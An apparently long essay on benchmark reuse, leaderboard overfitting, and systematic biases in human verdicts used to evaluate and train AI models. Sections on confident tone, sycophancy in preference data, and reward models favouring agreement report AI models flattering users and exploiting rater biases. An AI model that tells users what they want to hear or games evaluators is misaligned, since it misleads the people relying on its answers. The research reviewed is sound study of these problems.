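*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference. Suppose that everything a developer has learned from the test set fits into b bits. A developer who follows a fixed strategy can then have ended up with at most 2^b different systems. Someone could in principle have listed all of these in advance, so the bound for fixed systems applies with 2^b systems, and the error is at most about √(b / n). A score on 10,000 items can take 10,001 values, which is about 13 bits.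 After k such scores, b is about 13k, so the error can be of the order of √(k / n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Giving developers fewer bits of information about the test set therefore protects it.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout for this purpose. It needs two sets of items from the same source: a training set, which the developer can study freely, and a holdout set, which only the procedure can read. It works as follows:

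1. The developer submits a system, or any other quantity to be checked.
2. The procedure computes its average score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the developer learns only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more, the developer receives the holdout score with further random noise added.

A developer whose system scores 82% on the training set and 81% on the holdout set learns that the 82% is about right, which is one bit of information. If the holdout score is 74%, the developer gets a figure near 74% and knows that the system has fitted quirks of the training set. The 400 random lists would all score about 50% on both sets. With a threshold of a few points, the procedure would return "they agree" every time, so the developer would learn nothing that could be used to build a majority.

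The answers are guaranteed to stay accurate however the developer chooses the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items, as long as the number of times the developer overfits the training set grows no faster than the square of that number. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here it hides the influence of any one test item.

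### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method is simpler and fits a public leaderboard. The leaderboard displays a participant's best score and updates it only after a clear improvement. Suppose the displayed score is 70% and the required margin is one point. If a new submission gets 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%, and the participant cannot tell whether the change helped slightly or did harm. If the next one gets 71.4%, the leaderboard rounds to the nearest point and shows 71%.

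With a margin of one point, a score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. The participant learns almost nothing from the other submissions. In the coin-toss example, perhaps one or two of the 400 lists would change the displayed score.

A wider margin leaks less, but it also makes the displayed score less precise. The best compromise gives an error of at most about

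(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for any sequence of k submissions. This is a guarantee only for the best score so far. That restriction is what makes the method possible, since theorists have shown, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient procedure can accurately score many more than n² systems if a hostile participant picks each one after seeing the earlier scores.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for systems fixed in advance. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the error bound with 10,000 items is 4.6 points for the Ladder and one point for fixed systems. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) lowers the Ladder's bound to about 2.5 points by adding random noise to the comparisons and the displayed scores. It also describes a practical attack that badly distorts the original Ladder's scores but has little effect on the noisy version.

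Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets its own margin with a test of statistical significance, and ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, so the method did little harm to honest participants, although there was little overfitting for it to prevent. It is weaker when one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

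Neither method addresses shared bias, because both only help to estimate accurately how a system would score on new items judged in the same way. Both also assume that developers learn about the verdicts only through scores, but a company that trains a reward model on stored verdicts has the verdicts themselves.

### What a decade of reuse did to ImageNet

The makers of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 used neither method, so by the worst-case bound both benchmarks could have become useless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether they had in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set for each. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures from Flickr, which the original team had also used, from about the same period as the originals, and hired crowdworkers to check them using the original instructions.

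The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new pictures, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The drop had three possible causes: bad luck in drawing the new pictures, adaptation to the old ones, or a real difference in difficulty. With 10,000 pictures, luck could account for only about one point. Adaptation was also unlikely, because the newer models lost less than the older ones despite having more years of tuning behind them.

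On ImageNet, the new score was close to 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points. By that formula, a model that scored 60% on the old pictures loses 13.6 points, and one that scored 80% loses 11.4. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. This rules out the most damaging kind of adaptation, in which researchers raise the old score without improving the models. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out a kind that makes every model's score drop by about the same amount on the new test.

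That left a difference in difficulty, and they traced much of it to the human validators. Crowdworkers had looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed, say, a goldfish. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only how they used this number:

| How the pictures were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
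|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures, and a reasonable person could have published any of them as the new ImageNet. The choice of set changed the average score by about 14 points, which is as wide as the range of scores across nearly all the modern models tested.

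The matched set was much harder even though its selection frequency was slightly above the old set's 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that chance error in the workers' verdicts had spoiled the matching. In their analogy, one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone who wants to match the piles flips every coin ten times and takes the fair coins that came up heads each time. The two sets look identical on those ten flips, but on the next ten the fair coins would land heads only about half the time.

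Only about ten workers had judged each new picture, and most Flickr candidates were worse than the pictures in ImageNet, which had already passed a filter. A candidate rated as highly as a good ImageNet picture had therefore probably been rated too highly. This is another case of the winner's curse, this time in how the test was built, and it made the new test too hard.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one, although the two sets had earlier appeared to match. After they corrected for this difference, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. The remaining drop could come from adaptation, from other differences between the sets, or from both. So adaptation to ImageNet probably lowered accuracy by a few points at most after nearly ten years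 of heavy use, while noise in one round of human validation accounted for about eight points of the original drop.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are only two benchmarks, both made up of images. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. The private part works like a new test set from exactly the same source, so it avoids the problem that complicated the ImageNet study.

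In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores nearly always rose together. In the one clear exception, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test data were not equivalent. Among the top 10% of submissions, where adaptation should be worst, the gap between public and private scores was typically under one point. Two other competitions had larger gaps there, and both had very little test data. One had a public test set of 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 items from only seven people.

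There were still signs of adaptation, as gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The study is good evidence that people rarely overfit a large test set by accident, though many Kaggle answers are recorded facts, such as which insurance policy a customer bought, rather than human judgements. In the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), supporters of such competitions write that they were "deeply surprised" that so much reuse had done so little harm.

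### Why the damage was small

One explanation is that researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggested that someone who uses a test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best learns very little from the failures. Scientific publishing encourages this habit somewhat, because papers mostly report improvements.

Similarity between models also limits the harm from reusing a test set. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models that succeed on the same pictures benefit from the same luck in which pictures the test set contains, so testing a second one adds less chance of a misleadingly high score than testing an unrelated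 model would.

Mania and colleagues turned this into a better bound for systems fixed in advance. The usual calculation allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures before the risk that any score is off by more than one point reaches 5%. Taking similarity into account roughly quadruples that number. They proved a related result for systems that depend on earlier scores, but it holds only if the possible systems are similar enough, and a hostile participant could submit unrelated ones, such as the coin-toss lists.

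Later studies measured the effect of tuning directly. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how quickly a model learns. A search overtunes if the settings it picks look better than ones it tried earlier but do worse on new data. About 60% of the searches did not overtune at all.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models of 40 kinds on two image tasks and three language tasks. They chose the settings either on a separate validation set or on the test set itself, which textbooks forbid. Tuning on the test set raised the average score of every kind of model, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on one of the language tasks. For 35 of the 40 kinds, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

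When every model had been tuned on the test set, the ranking barely changed because all of them had the same advantage. It stayed the same on three of the five tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models with almost equal scores swapped places. But when only one model in a comparison had been tuned this way, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival that should have beaten them.

Each search behind this result tried only 30 randomly chosen settings and did not use earlier scores to pick the next ones, so it leaked less information about the test data than a determined developer's search would. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

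### Rankings replicate, score levels do not

Moritz Hardt, who wrote the Max Planck essay, also worked on the Ladder, the reusable holdout, the Kaggle study and the similarity study. He concludes that a benchmark's ranking of models usually carries over to other data, but the scores usually don't, even when the data are similar. He therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

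His most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. It is as large as ImageNet but consists of noisy material from the web. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Since nobody had tuned these designs on ImageNot, the ranking must reflect something more general than familiarity with ImageNet's pictures or its validators.

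The Ladder and model similarity explain part of this, and equal tuning may explain more. Hardt does not claim to explain it fully. He writes that the field neglected the theory of benchmarks and got away with it "mostly by sheer luck".

Hardt also doubts that rankings will stay as stable for language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training pictures, so a better score meant a better method. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know what was in them. One model may have seen thousands of questions like those in the test and another very few. Hardt compares them to two students, the weaker of whom has prepared more for the exam. In Fregonara and colleagues' terms, this is the unfair comparison, in which rankings did change.

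Hardt's remedy is to train every model briefly on the same examples of the task before testing it. This removes an advantage that comes from practice alone. However, it requires access that companies may not grant to outsiders, and it would also teach every model whatever habits the validators showed in those examples.

There is still little direct evidence on whether rankings of the largest language models stay reliable when the same verdicts are reused. The language models in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment had at most 142 million parameters, and each learned its task from a known set of examples. Hardt has become more critical of current practice. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, a Quanta Magazine interview from October 2026, introduces him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

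### Search engines and pooled verdicts

Search engine researchers have reused human verdicts for much longer. Since 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where teams test their search systems on a shared collection of documents. Human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each search request, and other researchers reuse those verdicts for years.

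A typical collection in the 1990s had about half a million documents and 50 requests. Judging every document for every request would have taken 25 million verdicts, so TREC used pooling. Each participating system returned a ranked list, the organisers merged the top 100 or so documents from each list, and an assessor judged only the documents in this pool. Documents outside the pool counted as irrelevant.

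Stored verdicts can be unfair to later systems. Suppose a new system returns ten documents for a request, and eight are relevant. If two of the eight were never in the pool, the system gets credit for only six. A system that searches in a new way may lose a lot of credit like this, while one that resembles the original participants loses little because they will have found most of the same documents. This error is the opposite of the one tuning causes, since it underrates a system for being different.

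Justin Zobel measured this in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). He took one participating system at a time, removed from the pool the relevant documents that only this system had found, and scored it again as if it had not contributed to the pool. The scores usually changed very little, and he concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable. But he also estimated that the pools contained at best 50% to 70% of the relevant documents, so the systems missed far more relevant documents than their scores suggested. The rankings were therefore more reliable than the scores themselves, as was also the case with ImageNet two decades later.

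*Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, by Chris Buckley, Darrin Dimmick, Ian Soboroff and Ellen Voorhees (2007), describes a case where the rankings were at risk too. The collection had grown to about a million news articles, but the assessors couldn't judge many more documents than before. Most systems ranked articles containing the words in the request's title highest, and a collection that large had enough of these to fill the pool, so assessors rarely saw relevant articles that used other words.

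One system exposed the problem by finding many relevant articles that all the others had missed. Its developers had built its searches from relevance verdicts on an older collection. When Buckley and colleagues repeated Zobel's test on this system, its score fell sharply. A similar system that arrived a year later, too late to contribute to the pool, would have looked much worse than it was.

Zobel's test can detect this bias only if at least one participating system searches differently from the rest. If they all favour the same kind of document, removing the documents any one system contributed changes almost nothing, and the pool looks fair. Similarity between systems, which helped protect ImageNet from overuse, can therefore hide a gap in the stored verdicts. Researchers who test a new system on an old collection can at least count how many of its top results nobody has judged, and pay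 assessors to judge them.

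## What validators get wrong in the same direction, and how systems learn it

Extra verdicts can fill a gap in a collection, but they do not correct a mistake that validators keep making. A system can learn such a mistake from stored verdicts and score higher for it. Some of these mistakes come from the particular people who built a dataset or the procedure they followed, and different people or a different procedure can expose them. Others, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident, are common to most readers, so new validators largely repeat them.

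### Habits of particular annotators

Many datasets for testing language understanding consist of questions and answers written by paid workers, and often a few dozen people wrote most of them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether a model could score well by learning these workers' habits. They trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, on three such datasets. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions on science and everyday knowledge. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

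They first added to each example a code identifying the worker who wrote it. The code contains no information about the question's subject, yet accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though that may have been chance. BERT could also recognise some of the most productive workers from their writing alone. It was good at recognising the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but poor at recognising MNLI's workers.

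The researchers then tested BERT on examples from workers whose examples it had never seen. For each dataset, they held out five groups of five workers, one group at a time, and compared BERT's accuracy on that group's examples with its accuracy on a random set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, and rose for others.

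To check whether some workers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a held-out worker's examples into the training data, repeating this for each of the most productive workers. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that worker's other examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the questions were not too hard in themselves. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which is far larger, with about 400,000 examples from 380 workers.

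These workers wrote both the questions and the answers, so the experiment cannot separate their writing habits from their judgement. Someone who only votes between two replies leaves fewer traces for a model to learn. The experiment still shows that a random split into training and test data can overstate what a model has learned, because the same people's habits appear in both sets. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for each set.

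### ImageNet's pictures with new labels

A labelling procedure can have the same effect. ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of, for example, a desktop computer and asked workers whether each picture showed one. A photograph of a desk might show a computer, a monitor and a keyboard, which are all ImageNet categories, but it received only the label used in the search that found it. Workers saw one proposed label at a time and also accepted some wrong ones, such as "quill" for a feather boa.

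In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked whether progress on the benchmark had begun to reflect this labelling procedure. They collected new labels for the same 50,000 validation pictures. Six models proposed labels for each picture, and the researchers kept the original label where all six agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 pictures, five workers judged which of up to eight proposed labels, shown side by side, applied. The researchers combined these judgements, giving more weight to workers who seemed more reliable. A picture could end up with several correct labels, and a model had to name only one of them.

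Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half, which were mostly newer. Part of this decline may only reflect that the best models had less room to improve, since they already scored about 90% on the new labels.

A second, more direct test compared models with random choice among correct labels. A model that recognised everything in a picture and named one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time on pictures originally labelled "desktop computer". Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time. It had learned which of several correct labels the original procedure tended to assign. The top models also beat random choice across a set of 253 ambiguous categories. They had become better at the task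 itself too. When people examined the remaining errors, they found fewer clear mistakes among the stronger models.

Recht and colleagues found that gains on the old ImageNet test carried over fully to new pictures, which seems to conflict with this result. But they labelled those pictures using the original procedure, whereas Beyer and colleagues relabelled the existing test pictures using a different one. A system that has learned the biases of a labelling procedure keeps its advantage wherever that procedure is used, so a faithful replication of a benchmark cannot detect this kind of adaptation.

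Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same pictures with a team of seven trained annotators. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any ImageNet category. The new labels changed the scores of some models much more than others:

| Model | Accuracy on old labels | Accuracy on new labels | Accuracy on single-label pictures whose old label was wrong |
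|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (language model) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (language model) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| EffNet-L2 (image classifier) | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 (image classifier) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The image classifiers learned from ImageNet's training pictures, while the language models learned from much broader data. The classifiers are far more accurate overall, but they do about ten points worse than the language models on pictures whose old label was wrong, as one would expect if they had learned the original procedure's mistakes along with the categories. A weakness of the comparison is that the annotators could see anonymous suggestions from other models, including language models in a later round of checks, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced the new labels.

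### Do language models copy wrong answer keys?

BERT and the image classifiers of 2020 learned each task from its own labelled examples, so they were likely to pick up the labellers' habits. Today's language models depend much less on any one dataset. One way to test whether they still pick up these habits is to look at questions whose answer key is wrong. A model that answers from knowledge should usually disagree with the key, while a model that has learned the key, or the habits behind it, should match it.

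*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) made such a comparison for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An earlier expert review had found errors in 374 of 5,984 questions, or 6.25%. The paper used the models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty, with higher scores meaning harder questions. The flawed questions averaged 1.86 and the others −0.10. If models had widely learned the wrong answer keys, the flawed questions should have looked about as easy as the rest.

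The best models lose points when they do not reproduce errors in a test's answer key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests where a system must decide, for example, whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Based on three professional lexicographers' review of the suspicious items in a standard test set, the researchers changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the corrected version, the best models score around 95%, and the top three model families are too close to rank.

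The same study found that older systems had learned errors from their training labels. The researchers had leading language models relabel SemCor, a widely used training collection, and then retrained three older systems without changing their design. All three improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. The experiment does not show how many of the old errors were consistent habits and how many were slips, since training on either kind can make a system less accurate.

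Averages over many models can hide one that does follow wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such models by collecting answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of several replies, which is the job of a reward model or automated judge. For each item, they described the probability that a model matches the key as

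P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is b, and a sets how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Very weak models match the key with probability c and very strong ones with probability d.

Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. The second fit is better when more able models are less likely to match the key, which suggests the key is wrong. They took the 200 items with the strongest signs of a wrong key and set aside those with no clear best answer. GPT-5.4 weighed arguments from several strong models and judged 95% of the remaining keys wrong. People had checked many of these keys, but the original error often came from an automatic rule or an older dataset.

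Most reward models were not especially likely to match the suspect keys. The exception was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranked high on a leaderboard for one of the benchmarks. On items where the task is to pick the better reply, it matched 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its 40 million training pairs draw on public collections of preferences, so they may include the benchmark items. Its developers may instead have tuned it to these benchmarks, or it may apply the same rule of thumb that produced the wrong labels. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the developers have not released the training data.

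A model can also give the answer in the key when that answer no longer fits the question. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions to contradict the originals and let models say they did not know. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions. The paper attributes this to memorised answers, but careless reading could have the same effect because the model also had a source text that supported the original answer.

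### Why a confident tone hides errors

Replacing the annotators helps little if the new ones judge in the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what makes crowdworkers approve of an answer. One group looked for ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5.

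Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, perhaps because they take effort to find. Workers' general impression of a text also influenced their judgments. As an attention check, the researchers had included some answers to a different prompt. These were off topic but no less accurate than the model's other answers, yet workers reported more factual errors in them.

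The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers reported more errors in them than in the ordinary answers.

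Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. That alone does not prove a bias, since good answers may deserve to sound confident. The error counts are better evidence because the workers were supposed to report factual mistakes, not how much they liked the answer. The counts are still imperfect evidence, since the researchers who supplied the "true" rates had a hypothesis to test. Complex language misled the workers less, barely changing their estimates of factual errors.

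The evidence on length in these studies is less direct. Hosking and colleagues cite a comparison of answers to programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers who ran it attributed the preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. But they did not compare longer and shorter versions of the same answer, and the longer answers may also have explained more.

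Reward models seem to learn more about what people like than about facts. All six in Land and Bikel's study did better on tests of preference than their overall ability would predict, and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. The differences were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of the models' ability. Some of this specialisation is expected, because developers build reward models to compare replies. But it means that a high score on preference tests is weak evidence that a reward model can detect a confidently stated falsehood.

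### Agreement with the reader

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question but admitted to being "really not sure", accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

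To find out whether human verdicts encourage such behaviour, they analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. The researchers then fitted a formula for the probability that a worker prefers reply A to reply B:

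P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature in the workers' choices. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time.

Other things being equal, a single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. The workers also favored truthful replies, but a reply can't be truthful and also agree with the user when the user is mistaken. In a separate test, people usually, but not always, preferred a truthful correction to a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake.

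A reward model can pass on the same mixture. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of many replies. As they picked from more replies, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The chosen replies were less truthful than those chosen with the same reward model when the user in the conversation explicitly asked for the truth. So the reward model could favour truthful replies more strongly than it did in ordinary use.

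Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. It used three collections of human preferences: Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four replies at a time. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The model's judgments matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test cases.

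The table shows the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable reply was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable reply was preferred, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
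| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In all three collections, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of the preference also appears in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

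On Chatbot Arena, the agreeable reply had its biggest advantage when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, where correction was most needed. On Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The difference may come from who gives the verdicts and what they are asked to do. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own prompts, while Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values and may have prompted more careful thought. So a preference for agreement is common but not fixed, and collecting verdicts differently might weaken it.

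Even accurate verdicts can teach a system to agree too much. Suppose 80 of 100 users make a true claim, 20 make a false one, and validators always choose the accurate reply. The reply that agrees with the user then wins 80 comparisons out of 100. A reward model that cannot check the facts will predict these verdicts best by always favouring agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest balancing the data to include enough cases where the right reply contradicts the user.

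### Ratings without a settled preference

All of this assumes that a rating expresses some preference, however biased. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People may do the same when they rate a chatbot's reply.

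In PRISM, a collection of ratings on a 100-point scale, one person rated three identical chatbot replies to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, and in another 14 the person seemed to have judged the reply by different standards each time. For example, one person gave the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Because the researchers picked cases with large differences, these numbers do not measure how often ratings overall reflect no real preference.

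A second collection, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often wording matters. Its annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

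In PluriHarms, such inconsistency was associated with lower harm ratings, so averaging would not remove it as it would random error. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's view of whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of this link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether removing the least consistent annotators' ratings would produce better reward models.

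Unsettled preferences can also contribute to shared bias. People without a firm view tend to go by whatever is most noticeable, and almost everyone notices a confident tone or a neat layout, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. The inconsistencies remained among annotators who had passed attention checks, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain them. Another objection is that someone who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference that is still worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person is weighing real considerations, but not when the choice depends on the wording or order of the options.

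### What happens when people label the same items again

If verdicts on hard items are unstable, a second group of people may produce a different answer key. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) tested this on nine of the ten datasets covered by *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*. In the latter study, five crowdworkers had voted on each suspicious label. Wong and colleagues repeated the votes with new crowdworkers.

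On three text datasets, the new majority votes agreed with the old ones about as often as chance would predict. For film reviews, the two votes matched on 59.0% of items, compared with 55.9% expected by chance. Agreement was better on the six image datasets, with scores between 0.38 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers in some fields treat 0.6 as the minimum acceptable score. These items were unusually difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable the full datasets are. But they cast doubt on how many labels in the three text datasets were really wrong.

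More experienced workers gave more reproducible verdicts. Wong and colleagues gave 100 items from each dataset to workers who had completed at least 100,000 tasks on the platform with good approval rates. Agreement between two majority votes rose from 0.07 to 0.64 for Amazon product reviews, but hardly changed for ImageNet, from 0.435 to 0.444. The samples are small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that choosing better validators can help when combining the votes of poor ones does not.

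Sometimes the question itself causes disagreement. The three lexicographers who worked with Philippov and colleagues agreed only moderately on the hardest items, scoring 0.54 on a similar scale, despite their training. When the researchers merged dictionary senses that differ only slightly, the lexicographers agreed more often and the models' accuracy rose.

### When a bias is a real preference

A defender of human verdicts can reply that some supposed biases are good judgement. Clear headings help a reader find information, and a short answer saves time. A preference for neat layout is a bias if the benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness, but it is at least partly justified if the benchmark is meant to measure usefulness to a reader.

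The best way to tell a justified preference from a mistake is to change one feature of an answer and measure the effect with something other than approval. Hosking and colleagues came close to this with tone. When answers sounded confident, people overlooked factual errors that they had been asked to find, which is a mistake by their own standards. If they had only enjoyed the style, their overall ratings would have risen but their error reports would have stayed accurate. A similar test for layout could give people the same answer with and without headings and measure how quickly and accurately they find a fact in it. A preference for headings is justified if they help, but if people do no better with them, they are overrating how useful the answer is.

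Another approach is to check whether a preference appears only where it makes sense. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for the preference for agreement, which looks like good judgement when the claim is valid and like bias when it is invalid. The same check could apply to length, by comparing people's choices on questions that need a long explanation with their choices on questions that need only a date.

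Ghafouri and colleagues add tests of whether a preference is settled. A genuine preference should stay much the same over time and under different wording, fit with the person's related views and predict what they do. A preference that passes these tests reflects more than the way the question was asked, but it may still be a poor guide to quality, because a person can consistently trust answers because they sound confident.

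Treating every stylistic preference as a bias can also damage a benchmark. RM-Bench, one of the tests in Land and Bikel's study, checks whether style sways reward models. In its hard version, the reply labelled correct is deliberately brief, and the other is detailed but contains an inserted error. Some of the brief replies leave out so much that a reader might reasonably prefer the detailed one. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the hard chat items as probably mislabelled, compared with 15% of the easy ones. But the method relies on the judgement of strong language models, and if those models also favour long answers, some of the flagged labels may be right. Chatbot Arena's statistical correction for style has the same problem, since it cannot separate voters' preference for length from their preference for what the extra length explained.

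## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

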